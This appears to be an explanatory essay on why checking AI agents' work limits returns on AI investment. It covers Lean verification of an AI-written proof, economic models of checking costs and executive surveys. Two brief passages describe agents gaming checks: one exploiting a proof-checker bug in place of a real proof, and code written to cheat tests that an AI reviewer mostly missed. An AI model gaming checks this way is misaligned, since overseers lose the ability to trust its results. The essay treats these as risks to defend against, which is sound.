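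On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. Someone reading one line a second for 40 hours a week would need more than two years to read it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one program checked the whole proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another took about 28 minutes on 80. The community that maintains Lean certified the proof as correct the day after its release.

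The checking programs can have bugs too. Breitner recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good at finding such bugs that year, and that some people worried an agent might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has never seen an agent try this without being told to. As a precaution, people run several independently written checkers, in the hope that no two have the same bug. Breitner's own checker comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), the checkers also worked from an exported copy of the proof, which hidden code in the original files could not affect.

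A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what it should. This is easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement is about one line in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The statement is that, with the point 1 excluded, every input where the zeta function is zero has real part 1/2, except the negative even numbers. Experts had already vetted that line, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that.

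Other statements are harder to check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematics blog post, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of this false statement would pass. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because its proof can pass every check.

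In October OpenAI published many mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post reports that its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully.

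People also have to work out what a proof means. The certificate establishes that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but mathematicians still have to find and explain the new ideas in those 17 million lines. They can use the theorem immediately, but they have to understand the method before they can apply it to another problem.

### Which work has a cheap check

Formal proof can also cover software, as Breitner's checker shows, but only if someone can state exactly what the program should do. People can do this for a proof checker or a sorting routine, but not for a persuasive advertisement. Most work that people give to agents lies between these extremes.

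| Work | Cheapest useful check | What is left for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | A proof checker | Is the statement the intended one? |
| Making a program faster | Timing it and running its tests | Is the gain worth the extra complexity? |
| Extracting figures from documents | Comparing each figure with its source passage | Is the passage the right one? |
| Changing shared code | Tests and AI review | Does it solve the problem without causing others? |
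| Research on the web | Opening the cited sources | What did the agent fail to find? |
| Design, video and 3D work | None reliable enough yet | Nearly everything |

People can sometimes make an agent's work easier to check by asking for it in a different form. For example, if an agent lists a floor plan's dimensions along with the drawing, a simple program can compare them with the client's measurements, though it can't judge whether the bathroom would be pleasant to use.

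To show that an AI judge can take over checking some kind of work, its developer would have to test it on output from models newer than those used to tune it. The freelance judge looked accurate on the models it was tuned on but failed on the next ones. Experts would then check a random sample of the work the judge approved. If they found nothing wrong in 299 approved results, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its approvals were bad. They would also have to check some of the rejected work, because a judge that approved almost nothing could pass this test and still be useless.

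The experts would need to be more careful than an ordinary reviewer, who might miss the same errors as the judge. Planting known errors partly avoids this problem, and the owner can test the current human reviewers on the same set. If they catch half the errors, as the participants judging web research did, a judge that catches 80% would be an improvement, although it would still miss one in five.

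## What the cost of checking means for returns on AI investment

Companies are spending enormous sums on AI. If checking agents' work stays expensive while everything else about agents gets cheaper, the cost of checking could limit the return on that spending.

### Two cost curves and four zones

Catalini and colleagues, the economists who argue that checking is becoming the limit on growth, built a model around two costs. The cost of having an agent do a task is

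c_A = H / (K × (A + P))

where H is the task's complexity, K is computing power, A is public knowledge such as published research, and P is a company's private knowledge, such as its records of past cases. Doubling the computing power halves this cost. The cost of checking the result is

c_H = w × t / S

where w is an expert's wage, t is how long it takes for the truth about a result to come out, and S is the expert's experience. A programmer learns about some errors within milliseconds, when the code fails to compile, but a venture capitalist may wait years to learn whether an investment was good. Experienced people can often judge a result sooner, which makes checking cheaper. They also charge more, and if their wages rise faster than their experience, checking gets more expensive.

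A company automates a task if c_A is lower than the wage it would otherwise pay. It can afford to check the result if c_H is below its checking budget, B. These two conditions divide all work into four zones. The names are from the paper, and the examples are illustrations:

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone: copying fees out of fund documents | Runaway Risk Zone: writing a program too long for anyone to read |
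| Expensive to automate | Human Artisan Zone: mending a leaking pipe | Pure Tacit Zone: choosing which start-ups to fund |

More computing power moves tasks from the bottom row to the top. Catalini and colleagues expect that tasks will also move from left to right, because experts will become scarcer. In the simple version of their model, people gain experience by working and practising, and lose a fixed share d of it each year. In the long run it settles at

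S = (work + practice) / d

If agents take over half of the routine work, and people don't find another way to practise, experience eventually falls by half and every check costs twice as much. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". They cite a study in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other workers. This drop fits the argument, but it isn't evidence that experts are already scarcer, because those workers would have needed years to become experts.

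The experts who remain also help automate their own work. When they correct an agent, the company can keep the correction and train the next agent on it. This adds to P and lowers the cost of automating similar tasks.

### Why companies use work that nobody has checked

In the Runaway Risk Zone, a company can either do without the agent or use its output unchecked. Using it unchecked can be the profitable choice if others bear most of the damage. Suppose 2% of an agent's results are wrong and a check costs $50. Each error does $10,000 of damage, of which the company pays $1,000 and its customers the rest. Checking a result saves the company an average of $20 (2% of $1,000), so it loses $30 on every check. The same check saves the company and its customers a combined $200 on average.

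If the law made the company pay at least $2,500 per error, checking would be worth its cost. This is why Catalini and colleagues recommend stricter liability and insurance. In their model, both measures raise the checking budget B and move tasks back into the Safe Industrial Zone.

Slow feedback can lead to the same outcome even when a company bears the whole loss. One of the paper's examples is Zillow, a property company whose pricing software overvalued houses in 2021. Zillow lost its own money, so it had every reason to check, but it couldn't see an error in the software's price until it resold the house.

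### Does checking have to stay expensive?

Catalini and colleagues have not fitted their model to data. They don't estimate how much work falls into each zone or how fast people are losing experience. The model describes what would happen under certain assumptions, several of which are debatable.

Part of the result follows from a definition. Catalini and colleagues count any check that software can do, such as running a unit test, as execution. "Checking" then covers only what software can't do yet, so it will always need people. The programs that checked the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released in November 2026, therefore don't count as evidence against the model, although they did work that would have taken people years. Returns on AI depend on how much checking is left for people and how fast that amount shrinks, which can't be determined from a definition.

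The model also assigns no value to good work that is too expensive to check. Suppose agents do 1,000 hours' worth of work, the company can afford to check 40% of it, and 95% of the rest is what the company wanted. The equation for output counts the 400 checked hours, leaves out another 570 hours of useful work, and treats the remaining 30 as a drain on the economy. Unchecked work carries some risk, but it is clearly worth more than nothing. People already use a lot of agent-written code that has no recorded review, and Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agents' merged changes to Python projects were no more likely to introduce bugs than human ones.

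The paper says that output is "strictly capped" by people's capacity to check, but its main equations don't contain such a cap. They use the share of agents' work that is affordable to check, so ten times as many agents produce ten times as much checked work without any extra reviewers. Human judgement enters separately, through the formula

effective labour = J^(1−α) × M^α

where J is human judgement, M is work that people or agents can do to a measurable standard, and α is between 0 and 1. If α is one half and J stays the same, a hundredfold increase in M raises effective labour tenfold. The returns to additional agents diminish, but they never reach a ceiling. A ceiling appears if each result takes a reviewer a fixed number of minutes, as in the one-task model, where even a perfect agent could only triple a person's output. The verbal argument may well be right, but the equations need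 a limit on reviewers' hours to support it.

Catalini and colleagues allow for AI checking becoming very cheap, but they assume that an agent and its AI checker have the same blind spots, and they multiply the rate at which agents drift from their owners' intentions by a penalty much greater than 1. The right penalty seems to depend on the work. The AI judge of freelance projects accepted two to three times as much work as people did, whereas an AI reviewer looking for code written to cheat on a test approved only 1 of 172 cheats. So some kinds of checking will probably become cheap while others stay expensive, and a company's returns will depend on which kinds it needs.

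### Whether one deployment pays

A company can work out its own position without a model of the whole economy. Ahmadi Achachlouei gives a formula for banks that are considering an agent for checking their risk models, and it works for any repeated job. The agent pays for itself if the average number of net hours saved per job is greater than

h = (C/N + c) / r

where C is the fixed cost of introducing the agent, N is the number of jobs, c is the extra cost per job apart from staff time, and r is the cost of an hour of staff time. With a fixed cost of $100,000, an extra cost of $100 per job and staff at $150 an hour, the agent must save 67 hours per job if there are 10 jobs, 34 hours if there are 20, and 14 hours if there are 50. With an unlimited number of jobs, 40 minutes would be enough.

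These are net hours, after subtracting the time spent on checking and rework. Suppose the agent saves 40 hours per job before that subtraction. The table shows how the result depends on the hours subtracted.

| Checking and rework per job | Net hours saved per job | Jobs needed to break even | Gain or loss over 50 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 32 | 22 | +$135,000 |
| 16 hours | 24 | 29 | +$75,000 |
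| 26 hours | 14 | 50 | $0 |
| 32 hours | 8 | 91 | −$45,000 |

Cheaper computing would hardly change these results. Eliminating the extra $100 cost per job would save $5,000 over 50 jobs, while cutting one hour of checking per job would save $7,500.

Ahmadi Achachlouei requires the bottom of the 95% interval for net hours saved, not just the average, to be above the threshold. If a trial found an average saving of 24 hours with an interval from 10 to 38, the agent would fail a 14-hour threshold. The dollar figures are illustrative, and Ahmadi Achachlouei has not yet tested a real agent.

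A company can also give an agent credit for savings that came from something else. Before a bank can use an agent for this work, it has to digitise its records and set up automated tests, which save time on their own. Ahmadi Achachlouei demonstrates the problem with a script that only repeats what the automated tests reported. Under simple scoring, the script gets credit for finding three of five planted faults, although it found neither of the two that the tests had missed. A fair trial would give everyone the digitised records and tests, but only some of them the agent.

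The formula values every saved hour at $150, but an hour is worth that much only if the company uses it productively, such as by taking on more paying work, hiring fewer people or improving its product. If the saved hours go into longer meetings, the company has spent $105,000 on 50 jobs with no gain in its accounts.

### What companies report

Most executives say AI has not yet changed their company's productivity. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. The American and British executives were unpaid members of central bank panels, and recruiters had confirmed their identities. This matters because paid online surveys of executives attract many impostors.

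About 69% of the companies used AI, but 89% of executives said it had made no difference to sales per employee over the past three years. The average gain, including those who reported none, was 0.29%, so the other 11% must have averaged about 2.6%. An earlier abstract by Yotzov and colleagues gave the share reporting no effect as "over 80%".

These answers could miss small effects. Executives chose between no effect, an effect below 5% and one above 5%, so someone who suspected a gain of half a per cent may have chosen "no effect". The three years also began long before agents could do much useful work. For the next three years, the same executives expected an average gain of 1.4%, and those in the United States expected 2.3%.

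Another survey from the same winter found larger gains. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) uses 603 responses from a panel of American financial executives and 145 from other financial decision-makers. On average, respondents reported that AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025, and they expected a 3.0% gain in 2026.

The executives also estimated AI's effects on revenue and on the number of employees, and those answers imply a much smaller gain. In a revised version from May, based on 734 executives, Baslandze and colleagues calculate that AI raised revenue per worker by only 0.6% in 2025, with 1.8% expected for 2026. A finance department that finishes its reports in half the time is more productive, but the company doesn't sell more as a result.

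*The state of AI in 2026*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), found a similar gap between the gains reported for individuals and for companies. It surveyed 1,719 people at all levels of organisations in May and June. Of those who used AI at work, 80% said it had improved their own productivity, but only 37% of respondents said it had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit. That share was about the same as a year earlier, although the share of organisations using AI on a large scale had grown from 38% to 44%. Just 6% of respondents attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and called its value significant.

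McKinsey's 37% is higher than the 11% of executives who reported a productivity effect in the four-country survey, but the questions differ. McKinsey asked about any contribution to profit, and about a third of its respondents worked for organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, which tend to use AI more.

One in five of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation had limited its use of AI because of operating costs. The price of processing a given amount of text has fallen, but the amount companies process has grown faster. The 6% with the best results were about three times as likely as others to have limited their use of coding agents because of operating costs. For such heavy users, computing can be a much larger share of the cost than in the bank example, where it was $100 per job. Even so, 60% of respondents expected their organisation to spend more on AI over the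 next year.

All three surveys were finished by early June 2026, before the autumn models came out, so their results reflect what companies gained from older, less reliable agents, or often just from chatbots.

### How much of the shortfall is due to checking

These surveys don't separate checking from the other possible causes of low returns, but a rough calculation gives an idea of its effect. American employees told Yotzov and colleagues that they used AI for about 1.8 hours a week. If each of those hours saves one hour of other work before checking and repair, the saving is 4.5% of a 40-hour week. If people then lose 40% of that saving to correcting and verifying AI output, as in Workday's survey, 2.7% is left. But American executives reported a gain in sales per employee of less than 0.3%.

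On these assumptions, checking and repair reduce the possible gain by 1.8 percentage points, and another 2.4 points are lost because saved time does not fully turn into sales. Even if checking took no time, people who use AI this little could not gain more than 4.5%. For the average company, light use and unused time therefore seem to matter more than checking.

Other evidence suggests use is shallow. Baslandze and colleagues report that the median company with fewer than 500 employees expected to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026, or $357 per employee. The median for larger companies was $258 per employee, less than the cost of two hours of the bank's staff time. Most of the money goes on subscriptions and other operating expenses. Among companies that had not invested in AI in 2025, 42% said the technology was too immature and 36% said their staff were not trained to use it.

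But checking may be one reason use is shallow. People probably start with tasks where AI's work is easiest to check, such as drafting an email, and stop when checking its work on the next task would take as long as doing the task themselves. An executive who calls AI "immature" may mean that nobody can trust its work without reading it. The calculation would count both cases as shallow use, so it probably understates the cost of checking.

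Slow reorganisation is also hard to separate from checking. Nearly three-quarters of McKinsey's high performers said they had fundamentally redesigned how they work around AI, compared with a quarter of the others. They were also more likely to have decided when a person must validate AI output, so the companies that report the best returns did not get them by dropping human checks. There were only 92 high performers, though, and well-run companies may both redesign their work and make more money for other reasons. McKinsey also has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells advice on how to redesign work.

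Some returns don't come from saving time. In the survey of financial executives, companies that invested in AI to develop products or reach customers reported larger gains in revenue per worker, while those that invested to cut labour costs did not clearly gain more than others. These motives explained only a small part of the differences between companies. Still, a company that judged AI only by net hours saved could overlook the profit from a new product.

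### What AI companies earn, and what their customers get back

AI companies' sales are growing much faster than their customers' reported productivity. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing cited in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its quarter-on-quarter growth slowed to 47%, from 144% in the previous quarter.

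This revenue is what customers paid for Claude, not what they gained from using it, which could be far more or far less than $17 billion. At $150 an hour, they would need to save a net 113 million hours in a quarter to cover the bill, about the working time of 220,000 full-time employees. That seems achievable for a product with so many users, but the bill leaves out what customers spend on training staff and changing their systems.

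Repeat purchases are some evidence of value, especially when the buyers track their results, since customers who keep paying presumably expect to benefit. But some customers are still experimenting, and others pay because they fear falling behind their competitors. A manager who sees that the staff like a tool may renew the contract without knowing whether it has raised profits.

A buyer can also get good value from a seller that loses money. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, after an operating profit in the previous one, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. The loss was about 3% of revenue, so slightly higher prices would have covered it if customers had still bought as much. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are debt that can turn into shares.

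Investors in AI companies are betting on much higher sales. The same filing disclosed about $895 billion in spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Customers will probably not spend enough to cover such commitments unless they see returns themselves. Even if customers do see returns, competition between AI companies could push prices so low that customers keep most of the benefit.

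The wider industry is making a similar bet. As of the first quarter, five large cloud companies were on track to make more than $650 billion in capital investments in 2026, according to The Next Web's *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional*. Adding up AI-related revenues across the industry would overstate what final customers spend, because when a customer pays Anthropic and Anthropic uses the money to rent computers from a cloud company, both companies count the same dollar as revenue.

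National statistics can mislead for a similar reason. Harvard economist Jason Furman estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres has so far raised US output by about 0.3%. The effect is small for such a large boom because most of the money is spent on imports. The total is about 0.6% with the accompanying rise in the stock market, which can lead shareholders to spend more.

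Neither figure measures the benefit of using AI. A data centre adds to a country's output while people are building it, even if it never earns back its cost. Furman considers the signs of actual productivity gains "debatable and not large".

The benefits of AI can also go to customers, whose savings don't appear in the returns that firms report. If every accounting firm uses agents to do the same work in half the time, competition may force them all to cut their fees. Clients would then pay less, while the firms' profits would stay the same and their revenue per worker might hardly rise. Low reported returns are weaker evidence against AI's usefulness than they seem, although they would still be bad news for a firm that expected to keep the savings.

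### Delayed returns or a limit

The low returns so far may be a normal delay. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, but American productivity growth sped up in the late 1990s. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *How Might AI Change the Workplace?*, think AI is following a similar path. Companies first spend time on experiments, training and new ways of working, and the revenue comes later. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity can dip before it rises.

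In all four sectors studied, the productivity gains that the surveyed financial executives reported for 2025 closely match the gains in revenue per worker they expected for 2026. This would fit a delay of about a year before productivity gains show up in revenue. But the same people supplied both numbers, and the one for 2026 is a forecast. John Graham, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that there is "some level of delay", but also that the executives might be optimistic.

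Past forecasts of AI's effects are a reason for caution. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's survey respondents at organisations using AI expected it to reduce their workforce within a year. A year later, only 14% said it had. A smaller workforce isn't the same as higher productivity, but the gap suggests that companies expect AI to change them faster than it does.

Checking may instead hold returns down permanently. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise US total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years. According to Catalini and colleagues, he lowers this to below 0.53% because many tasks depend heavily on context and have no objective measure of success. People also find it hard to check an agent's work on those tasks. By contrast, Yotzov and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Briggs and Kodnani that generative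 AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker. The executives' forecast of 1.4% over three years, or about half a point a year, lies between the two.

Both explanations could be partly right. Catalini and colleagues themselves cite the J-curve, and they count systems for checking AI's work among the investments companies still have to make. If those systems make checking much cheaper, returns will rise after a delay. Otherwise, companies will get the gains from work that is easy to check, and further gains will come slowly.

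Researchers would need to follow the same companies for several years to tell whether returns are merely delayed or are limited by checking. They would need to record the time staff spend checking, along with AI use, revenue and headcount. If returns are merely delayed, companies that adopted AI early should see larger returns than later adopters, even in work that is hard to check, and should spend less time checking each result as the years pass. If checking limits returns, the gains should stay concentrated in work that is easy to check, while review queues grow and experienced reviewers' pay rises faster than that of similar staff. Researchers should also count refunds, security incidents and repairs, since a company that has stopped checking could look successful until its errors are discovered.

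An experiment could give an answer sooner. A large company could randomly assign its teams to four groups. The first would get better tests, source links and review tools, the second would get more powerful agents at the same cost, the third would get extra time to reorganise their work, and the fourth would continue as before. If the teams with better checking tools produced the most usable work per hour of staff time, checking would be the main limit at that company. If the teams with time to reorganise did best, the company would have more reason to be patient.
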